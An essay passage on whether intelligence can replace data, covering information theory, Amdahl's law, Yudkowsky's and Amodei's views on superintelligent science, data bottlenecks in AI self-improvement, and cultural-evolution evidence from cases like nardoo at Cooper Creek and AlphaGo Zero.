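Information theory measures evidence in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of possibilities, so n answers can single out one of 2^n equally likely hypotheses. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 hypotheses, and 20 bits for about a million.

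Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, that nothing already known makes any of them more likely than the others, and that a test takes a week. A chemist who tests one compound at a time may need 1,023 weeks, or nearly 20 years. A better chemist mixes 512 of the compounds and tests the mixture. The bacteria die only if the mixture contains the right compound, so either result rules out half of the compounds. By repeating this with the compounds that remain, the chemist finds the right one in ten weeks.

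An even better chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. The chemist then prepares ten mixtures at once. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. A week later, the ten results give the ten digits of the right compound's number.

Ingenuity has cut the time from 20 years to a week without any knowledge of which compounds are promising. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, as happens in this example. But however clever the chemist, the answer still takes at least a week, and nine yes-or-no tests cannot guarantee success because they have only 512 possible patterns of results.

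Real experiments usually provide less than one bit per yes-or-no result. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits, and the chemist needs at least 19 tests to be reasonably sure. If knowledge of chemistry ruled out all but 32 of the compounds, five error-free tests would be enough, but the chemist would be relying on what other people had observed.

### What computation can add to data

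The data-processing inequality is the exact form of Kelly's claim that contemplation cannot replace data. Let W be the state of the world, D some data about it and C a conclusion that somebody computes from the data. The mutual information I(W; D) is the average number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about the world. The inequality is

I(W; C) ≤ I(W; D).

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof, which counts the information that D and C together provide about W in two ways:

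I(W; D) + I(W; C | D) = I(W; C) + I(W; D | C).

The vertical bar means "given", so I(W; C | D) is the information about W that the conclusion adds for someone who already has the data. It is zero because the conclusion came from the data alone. The last term cannot be negative, so I(W; C) cannot be larger than I(W; D).

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that "no amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." Suppose a thief finds a torn piece of paper with the first two digits of a four-digit code. A hundred codes are still possible, and studying the two digits for a year won't make any of them more likely than the others. If the thief guesses that the owner used a year of birth, that guess relies on a second source of information, the thief's knowledge of how people choose codes.

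The inequality does not measure how much information the existing data contain. It also does not account for the work of extracting that information, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out. AlphaZero learned to play chess from only the rules and a training procedure, both of which are short. According to standard information theory, its large network therefore contains almost no information, since a mind with unlimited computing power could work out everything in it from the rules. Finzi and his colleagues think this clearly misses something, because no real mind has unlimited computing power.

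They propose a measure called epiplexity, which depends on how much computing an observer can do. Consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + bits needed to record the data with its help.

The length of that program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn. The other bits look random to the observer, even if a more powerful one could predict them. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which squares of a grid turn on or off. An observer with unlimited computing power would calculate every square, but a limited one can predict better by learning things that aren't written in the rules, such as which shapes appear, how they move and what happens when they meet.

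Computation can produce usable knowledge by working out what follows from something already known, which is why chess programs and mathematicians make progress without new observations. With enough computing power, we might also be able to largely deduce how cells age, because physicists know the laws that govern a cell's atoms very well. But somebody would still have to observe what a cell contains and how it is arranged, and no computer can come close to simulating all of its atoms over a human lifetime.

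### Learning without a free lunch

Past data alone do not imply anything about the future. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet cited against general intelligence. For example, four coin flips can come out in 16 ways. Two of these begin with three heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all 16 are equally likely, someone who has seen three heads has no reason to predict either. The same is true after any other first three flips, so every method of predicting the fourth is right half the time. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes the general version, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

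David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, does not believe that all problems are equally likely in reality. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who try out the same set of learning methods on part of their data. One then adopts the method that predicted best, and the other adopts the worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, they do equally well on new cases. Everybody would still choose the first scientist's approach, and Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state mathematically. He adds that a method works only if it suits the problems that actually occur, so it isn't enough to observe that some problems are more common than others.

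The assumption could be Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that learning from examples provably works if structured worlds are more likely than random ones. Nobody can prove by thinking alone that the world is structured, but one broad assumption of this kind covers a huge range of problems.

Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a coin's chance of heads from the flips so far, shows how little a learner can lose by not knowing that chance in advance. The rule assumes only that the chance is fixed and that every value is equally likely at the start. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI reply that someone who already knows the chance is 73% has little advantage over the rule, unless the first few flips are especially important. We can measure the advantage by how compactly each could record the results.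 For 200 flips, someone who knows the chance is 73% needs about 168 bits on average, while someone who starts out ignorant and uses Laplace's rule needs about 171.

Learning the chance precisely is another matter. To estimate it within a margin of d, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about

3.84 × 0.73 × 0.27 / d²

flips. That is about 76 flips for a margin of ten percentage points, 7,600 for one point and 760,000 for a tenth of a point. No amount of intelligence reduces these numbers if the flips are the only evidence. Large effects are cheap to detect and small ones are expensive, which is why it took a trial with more than 8,000 patients to measure the benefit of baricitinib for COVID-19.

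Yudkowsky concluded more generally from the rule that although a mind needs some experience, it does not necessarily need a lot, and gathering it could take three days rather than three decades.

### The third frame of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the same argument earlier in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale. Stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. People treat the changes as ones and zeros and notice that the sequence almost repeats every 16,384 bits, so they arrange it in rows. After about seven weeks, they have a grid of about four million bits. A second grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

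Scientists infer from these few grids that they are looking at moving objects in a five-dimensional world, and they work out much of its physics. People realize only millennia later that some of the objects are making signs with their tentacles. The senders, who are slow and rather dim, are trying to teach humanity to say "rock". Humanity outwits them in three of the senders' days, or half a billion years on Earth.

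Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available to him. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepted the limit from information theory that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But four million bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^4,000,000, although in practice much of a picture is repetition. He compared this limit to the limit on a supernova's power, which is finite but still far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand.

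A physicist who writes under the name titotal disputed the apple example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), but agreed that the first few frames would be very informative. A superintelligence might infer from them that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object and that it accelerates. Later frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. The main difficulty is that a falling apple looks the same under many different laws. The camera might be in an accelerating rocket, or the ground might attract everything. To conclude that masses attract each other, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple lies somewhere below the picture.

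Watching two apples fall would make Newton's theory look worse, because they fall side by side and do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and a closed chamber to keep out draughts. Early evidence for general relativity came from equally demanding measurements, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

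titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and another of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by programs that contained no theory of gravity. This makes it hard to see how such pictures could favour Einstein's theory over simpler ones.

However, titotal refuted a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's. A fast enough mind could probably write down the equations, as mathematicians write down many theories that describe no known world. But a theory that takes 100 bits to state is one of about 10^30 strings of that length, so listing it among them is not much of a discovery. Choosing it from the list takes evidence that a webcam can't provide.

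The story is more plausible for data that do contain the answer. In 2022 a member of the forum LessWrong ran a contest based on it. He published a file of numbers and gave readers two weeks to work out where they came from. His program had repeatedly taken two numbers, x and y, from the front of a queue and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back, halving any number that grew too large. *Alien message contest solution* reports that readers worked this out in two days. It helped that the numbers were in a standard computer format and that the file contained every number the program had used, whereas scientists rarely have such complete data.

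The organiser again used a short program for the sequel, *A much more alien message*, but hid its workings better and wrote that he would be "shocked if anyone solved this one". He could have made the task practically impossible with a cryptographic random number generator, whose output follows from a short program but looks like noise to anyone without the key. A mind can therefore fail for lack of computing power even when it has all the data it needs.

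A mind can also succeed with very little data if it already knows a lot. *Think Twice* describes a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to store. They already knew his face, which nobody could have learned from those 42 pixels. Someone who knows a thousand famous faces needs only ten bits to pick out one of them.

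### What a thousandfold speedup achieves

Even if a discovery needs little data, collecting them may take most of the time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the consequence. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time and that a fraction x of it, such as waiting for cells to grow, cannot go any faster. If the rest becomes s times as fast, the project takes x + (1 − x)/s, so the total speedup is

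1 / (x + (1 − x)/s).

As s grows, (1 − x)/s shrinks towards zero, so the speedup approaches 1/x but never exceeds it. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster but 30% of the work is waiting, the project goes only 3.3 times faster.

| Share of work that cannot speed up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
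| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |

The search that led to baricitinib took 48 hours and the trials took nearly two years, so a machine that did the search instantly would have saved two days.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guessed that AI research would go 50 times faster if the researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, which implies that only about 2% of the work cannot speed up. In the same passage, he guessed that making only the computers 1,000 times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. These guesses are hard to reconcile. If the factor is five, computers account for about 80% of the time, so faster brains alone could speed up the same work by at most a quarter.

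Both guesses can be right only if the researchers change the way they work, and Yudkowsky expected them to run smaller experiments that finish sooner. Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but a fast thinker has good reason to replace waiting with thinking. The chemist with 1,024 compounds did this by designing ten mixtures instead of testing the compounds one by one. *Think Twice* lists four ways to shorten experimental work: run experiments faster, make them more efficient, run many at once and choose the most useful ones. Kelly's argument is strongest where none of these helps, such as when each experiment takes years and depends on the result of the last.

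### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asks what would be in short supply if intelligence became plentiful. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and he expects five things to limit what they could achieve.

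One limit on intelligence is the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, people and even existing software. Another is the need for data. He agrees with Kelly that particle physics shows this, because theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Laws and habits also limit what intelligence can do, since an AI system that respects people's wishes has to follow the rules for clinical trials and cannot force anybody to adopt a new technology. Finally, physics sets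 limits, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Most of these limits weaken with time, and only the laws of physics are absolute. Intelligent machines could develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or help design faster clinical trials. Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

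He guesses that biology could progress at least ten times faster, making 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if at least 90% of the time biology now takes can be shortened. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

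CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems, because biologists spent some of those years on experiments to find out what it does in bacteria. Still, some of the delay was very likely due to people failing to see what they could do with it. Amodei doubts that progress could be 100 times faster, because too many experiments would have to succeed on the first attempt.

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. Larger effects take fewer observations to detect. If a coin's bias is twice as large, for example, detecting it takes a quarter as many flips. A much better drug could therefore have a much smaller trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough.

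Treatments for ageing are harder to test quickly, because even a perfect one would take decades to show that people live longer. Amodei thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 years, but he concedes in a footnote that people might not know within the five to ten years that it had happened. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let researchers test a treatment without waiting for people to die. But researchers would have to show that the markers predict how long treated people live, the same objection Kelly made to simulated cells. Blood samples stored decades ago in earlier studies could help identify good markers, but they can't show how a new drug changes the relation between a marker and lifespan.

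### Data for AI's own improvement

A lack of data could also slow the development of the AI systems that are supposed to do this research. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human text and from examples prepared by experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether this dependence on human data would stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software at an increasing rate.

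Its answer starts from the difference between a trained network and a learning algorithm. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. People likewise learn string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savanna. If AI systems could discover an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, they would no longer need millions of examples of every job. They could do most of the research needed to find it inside a data centre, without waiting for cells to grow.

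Forethought expects two shortages to slow AI systems down. The first is a shortage of good training examples. Companies can now improve their training data by paying experts to demonstrate their skills, but no expert can demonstrate skills that no human has. AI systems would have to construct better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual. The second, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", is a shortage of writing about new methods. Current models understand the standard methods of AI research partly because people have written millions of pages about them. When a model invents a new method, nobody has written about it, so the next model may be worse at using it.

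Progress can accelerate even if a shortage of data slows each step. Suppose successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months with plentiful data. If the shortage makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

This conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it doubled with every improvement, each step would take as long as the last, and if it grew faster than that, progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but nobody has observed AI systems improving themselves far beyond the human level. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of computing power could well prevent the acceleration, and that a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI systems can take over AI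 research.

After such an explosion, AI systems would still have to learn the details of most jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain over 300 years of experience. Such recordings may work well for accounting or factory work, because people already know how to do those jobs and a machine can learn by watching them. They do not help with ageing or particle physics, where nobody yet knows the answer.

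## Knowledge inherited from other people

Most of what people know about the world comes from observations that somebody else made. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that learning from others is how humans, a species from tropical Africa, came to live in almost every habitat on land. In their view, people may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one place. Each generation learns from the one before and adds a few improvements. Over many generations this produces cumulative culture, knowledge that no one person could have worked out.

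Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Staying warm requires clothes made from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is just thick enough. There are no trees for firewood, so heat must come from a carved stone lamp that burns seal fat with a moss wick. Getting the fat means finding a hole in the ice where a seal comes up to breathe, tethering a bit of down over it and waiting motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moves.

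The British explorer John Franklin's two ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. His men had a large library, three years' food and about two years to learn how to live on the island, but all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters there. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. But Amundsen had a crew of six, while Franklin had set out with well over a hundred men. The Netsilik lived in small groups, and so many sick sailors might not have found enough food in one place even if they had known what the Netsilik knew.

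### Nardoo at Cooper Creek

Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills left Melbourne in August 1860 with an expedition to cross Australia. They and two other men walked from a depot at Cooper Creek almost to the north coast. One of the four died on the way back. Burke, Wills and John King reached the depot on 21 April 1861, a few hours after the men waiting there had given up and left.

The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave the three men fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard spore cases that people grind into flour. The explorers later found the plant and made their own flour. Burke fell out with the Yandruwandha, who moved away, and by June the three men were living almost entirely on nardoo. Wills recorded in his journal that they ate four or five pounds of it a day between them and that he liked the taste, yet he kept getting weaker. "I cannot understand this nardoo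 at all", he wrote. He and Burke died around the end of June. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

Henrich retells the story in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) and gives a probable explanation, which biochemists proposed in the 1990s. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. People who lack this vitamin develop beriberi, which weakens the legs and can be fatal. The Yandruwandha mixed the flour with a lot of water, which dilutes the enzyme or washes it out, and baked their cakes in hot ash, which may help to break it down. The explorers adopted the food without following the whole method.

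Wills concluded that food in that country had too little sugar and fat. This was sensible, given what he knew. Nobody in 1861 had heard of vitamins, so he couldn't have suspected that a filling food could destroy one. The nardoo did no obvious harm on the day he ate it, and weeks later its effects looked like those of ordinary hunger. An experiment could have revealed the problem, but a recipe with ten steps that may or may not matter has 1,024 versions to compare, and each takes weeks to test on a person.

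The diagnosis came more than a century after the deaths. The men were also short of food, so nardoo may only have hastened their deaths. But they lacked knowledge that the people around them used every day, and their intelligence didn't make up for it.

### Improvement without understanding

The Yandruwandha didn't know about vitamins either. Boyd and colleagues explain how people can arrive at a good method without knowing why it works. Suppose you notice that your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, tapers less, and the sinew that strengthens it is plaited differently. You copy all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. If other people also copy the bows that shoot farthest, the better plait will spread, along with the irrelevant features. Somebody may then combine this plait with a better shape from the next village and make the best bow yet without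 inventing anything.

The improvements can be small and even accidental. If a design is not already the best possible, about half of all very small random changes improve it, while most large ones make it worse. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a respected hunter in West Greenland, tried to steady his kayak so that he could fire a gun from it. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but it didn't work well. Younger hunters copied him, but they were embarrassed by their crude rudders and moved them below the waterline to hide them. There the plates kept the kayaks steady, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined them into a keel.

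Children seem well suited to this kind of learning. When an adult includes pointless steps while opening a puzzle box, children copy them, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. Skipping them is more efficient on a puzzle box, but someone preparing nardoo who skipped every step without an obvious purpose might die. Faithful copying also preserves useless and harmful customs, as Boyd and colleagues acknowledge.

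In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave reasoning a larger role. He argued that people invent tools, traps and poisons by working out causes and effects, then improve them within a lifetime. He thought this intelligence evolved together with language and cooperation, because each made the others more valuable. For example, someone who discovers how to trap an animal can tell a friend and still have the knowledge, but this requires language, and the teller benefits only if the friend is likely to return the favour.

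Boyd and colleagues reply that copying does not help a population if it only saves people the trouble of learning. A simple model shows why. Suppose that learning something for yourself always works and brings a benefit of 1 but costs 0.3, which leaves 0.7. Copying is free, but in one generation out of ten the environment changes and everything people knew becomes useless. If a fraction p of the population copies people at random from the generation before, a copier's average benefit is

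0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p).

When copiers are rare, their benefit is 0.9 and they do better than learners, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers more often copy other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date. Once about 74% of people copy, the benefit has fallen to 0.7, and everyone is as well off as if copying had never evolved. To do better, people have to copy selectively, build on what they copy, or learn for themselves when that is easy. This is a good argument against the idea that culture merely spreads the effort of inventing over more people, but it doesn't refute Pinker's view that reasoning produces many of the improvements worth copying.

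### Two-year-olds and apes

If human success came mainly from greater general intelligence, young children should outperform apes on all kinds of problems. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and learning how to open a tube by watching a demonstration.

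| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks but about twice as good at the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special abilities for learning from each other, which develop before any general advantage in reasoning.

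Critics objected that the test favoured the children, because a human gave all the demonstrations and signals. A chimpanzee might learn more from another chimpanzee. The children had also been raised by humans for more than two years, so their social skills were partly learned. The study can't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things, and they plainly do not. It does suggest that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate the power of intelligence, is partly due to humans' greater ability to learn what others know.

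### A faster wheel

Boyd, the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and two colleagues tested whether students in Lille could improve a wheel without understanding how it worked. The wheel rolled down a one-metre track and had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start. Each student made five attempts to speed up the wheel, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student in a chain of five.

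Over 14 chains, the first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds on average and the last students' about 25, close to the best possible time of 23. When asked afterwards which of two wheels would be faster, the first students got 4.6 out of 10 right on average and the last 4.5. In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, but this did not noticeably speed up progress. Most theories covered at most one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, because they had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

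According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the test of understanding was flawed because one of its three possible answers, "no difference", was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have wrongly chosen it about a third of the time. Researchers in Lyon built a copy of the wheel, wrote new tests without this option, and found that understanding did improve along with speed.

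In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again became faster, and the written theories improved over the first four generations. People who built faster wheels wrote better theories but did no better at comparing pairs of wheels, so Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test measured the wrong skill. But each participant had read the previous one's theory, so some of the improvement in the theories may also be cumulative culture rather than a sign that each person understood the wheel better.

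With only 25 tries per chain and 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheel settings, the students in Lille also concentrated on plausible ones. Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, call this ability to reason about physical objects "technical reasoning" and consider it the source of cumulative technology. They see social learning as a catalyst that speeds the process up. They accept that nobody could acquire all the knowledge needed to survive in a habitat, but argue that everyone is clever enough to acquire each piece of it. In experiments they cite, chains of ten people built paper aeroplanes or wire towers, and the learners' technical reasoning predicted a chain's progress better than their ability to understand other people's thoughts did.

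Osiurak and Reynaud add that the students' poor theories don't contradict their own, because reasoning can be useful even when it rests on false or incomplete beliefs. That is fair, but it makes their theory hard to test, since almost any result would fit it unless people copied or experimented completely at random.

Real bow-makers only partly understand how their bows work. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of the Hadza, who hunt and gather food in Tanzania. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Boyd, asked 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 how small changes to a bow would affect its noise or the speed of the arrow. One question was whether the arrow would fly faster if the string sat farther from the bow. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs that engineers have measured but not others.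 Some of their choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance, and older men, despite decades of practice, knew no more about causes than younger ones.

So a community can make excellent bows with incomplete knowledge of how they work. Harris thinks reasoning could still play a role, because the bow-makers understood important parts of the design. Osiurak and Reynaud also point out that people often find it hard to put mechanical knowledge into words, so an interview may miss some of what a bow-maker knows.

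*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has copied a technique without knowing the reasons for it may be unable to adapt it when the usual materials run out. A recipe for nardoo is enough on Cooper Creek, but a traveller who knows only the recipe can't tell which unfamiliar plants need the same treatment.

### Group size and lost tools

If culture accumulates because people copy the best of what they see, larger groups should have an advantage because they have more people to copy. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports a 2013 experiment in which Derex and his team put 366 male students into groups of different sizes. The students played a computer game in which they made virtual arrowheads, which were simple, and fishing nets, which were harder. Groups of 16 were more likely than groups of two to retain both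 skills and improve them. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes another experiment, in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots. Chains of learners made much more progress when each person could watch five others than when each could watch only one.

Other researchers disagree. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had people make paper planes over several generations, and the smaller populations improved most.

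How people are connected may matter more than how many there are. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer experiment in which groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. The groups did best when they were large but only partly connected. If everyone can see everyone else, they may all copy the same early success, while separate groups can develop different ideas and combine them later. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, who beat thousands of people playing together against him online. Their numbers alone did not make up for his skill, although much of that skill came from earlier players' games and books.

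The argument about numbers began with Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making some tools, including bone ones, and stopped catching fish. In 2004 Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain its skills. In his model, which *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* summarises, learners copy the most skilled person they know, but imperfectly. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, and the copies vary by an amount β. With N learners, the skill of the best one changes in each generation by about

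−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

When there are many learners, at least one will probably surpass the teacher by luck or insight, but when there are too few, even the best copy is usually worse than the original and the skill declines. Harder skills disappear first because they need more learners to survive. A skill needs about 620 learners when α is seven times as large as β, and about 1,670 when α is eight times as large.

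However, the result depends on how copying errors vary. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses the objection that Henrich assumed a distribution in which exceptionally good copies are fairly common. Under his type of distribution, going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 improves the expected best copy by about half a standard deviation, compared with about a fifth of one under a bell curve. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size also matters much less if the model uses a different definition of complexity. Comparisons of real societies give mixed results too. Larger populations had more varied and complex tools in samples of 45 and 40 food-producing societies, but not in a sample of 34 hunter-gatherer societies like the Tasmanians'. The Tasmanians may also have dropped some tools because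 they no longer needed them.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer case of loss. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older, more knowledgeable people, and by custom the survivors buried their possessions with them. The group then had no kayaks, bows and arrows or fish spears, although fish were plentiful. For about 40 years, people with ordinary human intelligence needed these tools and remembered that they had existed, but could not work out how to make them. Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how, and they adopted the tools at once.

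### Children without a culture

Chollet makes a stronger claim about this dependence on culture. He writes that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and cites feral children, who grew up without human company and were never able to live as other people do.

The evidence from feral children is weak. Victor, a boy who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800, learned only a few words despite years of teaching. But the physician Philippe Pinel thought Victor had a mental disability from birth, which could also explain why his family abandoned him. Genie, an American girl whose father kept her locked up until she was 13, later learned many words but little grammar. Years of abuse and poor nutrition could explain some of her difficulties. The famous story of two Indian girls raised by wolves is probably false. No ethical experiment could separate the effects of lacking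 culture from the effects of everything else these children suffered.

Schools that opened in Nicaragua in the late 1970s brought together many deaf children who had no sign language in common. The children created one, and those who joined later made its grammar more systematic. They were able to build a language without inheriting one, but they needed each other to do it, and it took more than one generation of pupils.

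In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepts that children need other people, but denies that this limits all possible minds. He compares this need to the need for light in developing eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop well in a child who sees nothing, because it evolved in conditions where children reliably saw light. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, he argues, the brain would probably have evolved to develop without light. Children have likewise always had adults around them, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could develop without adults.

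This is a good reply to Chollet, because the needs of human children tell us little about what a machine must need. But it doesn't address the cases of the Franklin expedition and the Polar Inuit, who were adults with fully developed minds but lacked information about their surroundings. A machine that needs no upbringing would still have to get that information from somewhere.

### AlphaGo Zero

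Yudkowsky's main example of a mind that outgrew human culture is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. People have built up knowledge of Go for more than 2,000 years, and even the most talented person could not reinvent it alone. An earlier program, AlphaGo, first learned from human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

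Human knowledge could even be a hindrance. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on expert games. It predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program played better within a day. A player who starts from other people's ideas may explore less, like the students who inherited a theory about the wheel.

AlphaGo Zero inherited the rules of Go from its programmers, along with the fact that a position is equivalent to its mirror image and a learning method that took people decades of research to develop. It didn't need anyone else's experience because it could produce its own by playing. The rules are complete, so the program could simulate a game exactly without a real board or opponent. They also determine who has won, so it could work out the result of each game itself. It completed about 19 games a second, and losing did no harm. Because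 it played against itself, its opponent was never far too strong or too weak to learn from.

Working out how to eat nardoo safely has none of these features. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, a single trial takes weeks, the result is hard to interpret, and a mistake can kill. Yudkowsky writes that human civilization also "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since we didn't learn from aliens. That is true, but much of that self-play consisted of trials like these, which is one reason the learning took so long.

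He sees no strong reason why a future machine could not surpass people in the same way at reasoning or scientific investigation. This is plausible for mathematics and much of programming, but self-play in most of science would require a simulator as reliable as the rules of Go.

Machines can also inherit observations from people, as language models do when they learn from text. A machine can read far more than any apprentice, but only what somebody has recorded. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger point out that about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In 1861 the Yandruwandha taught each other to prepare nardoo by showing how it was done, so a model trained on every book in Melbourne would probably have known no more about preparing it than Wills did.

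## What very able people achieve in different surroundings

William Wills, an able man in a place he did not understand, starved at Cooper Creek while eating his fill of nardoo. One death cannot show how much surroundings matter in general, but researchers have measured the ability of thousands of young people and recorded what became of them. Their results show how well ability predicts what people achieve, and how much achievement differs among people of similar ability in different circumstances.

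### High scorers in childhood

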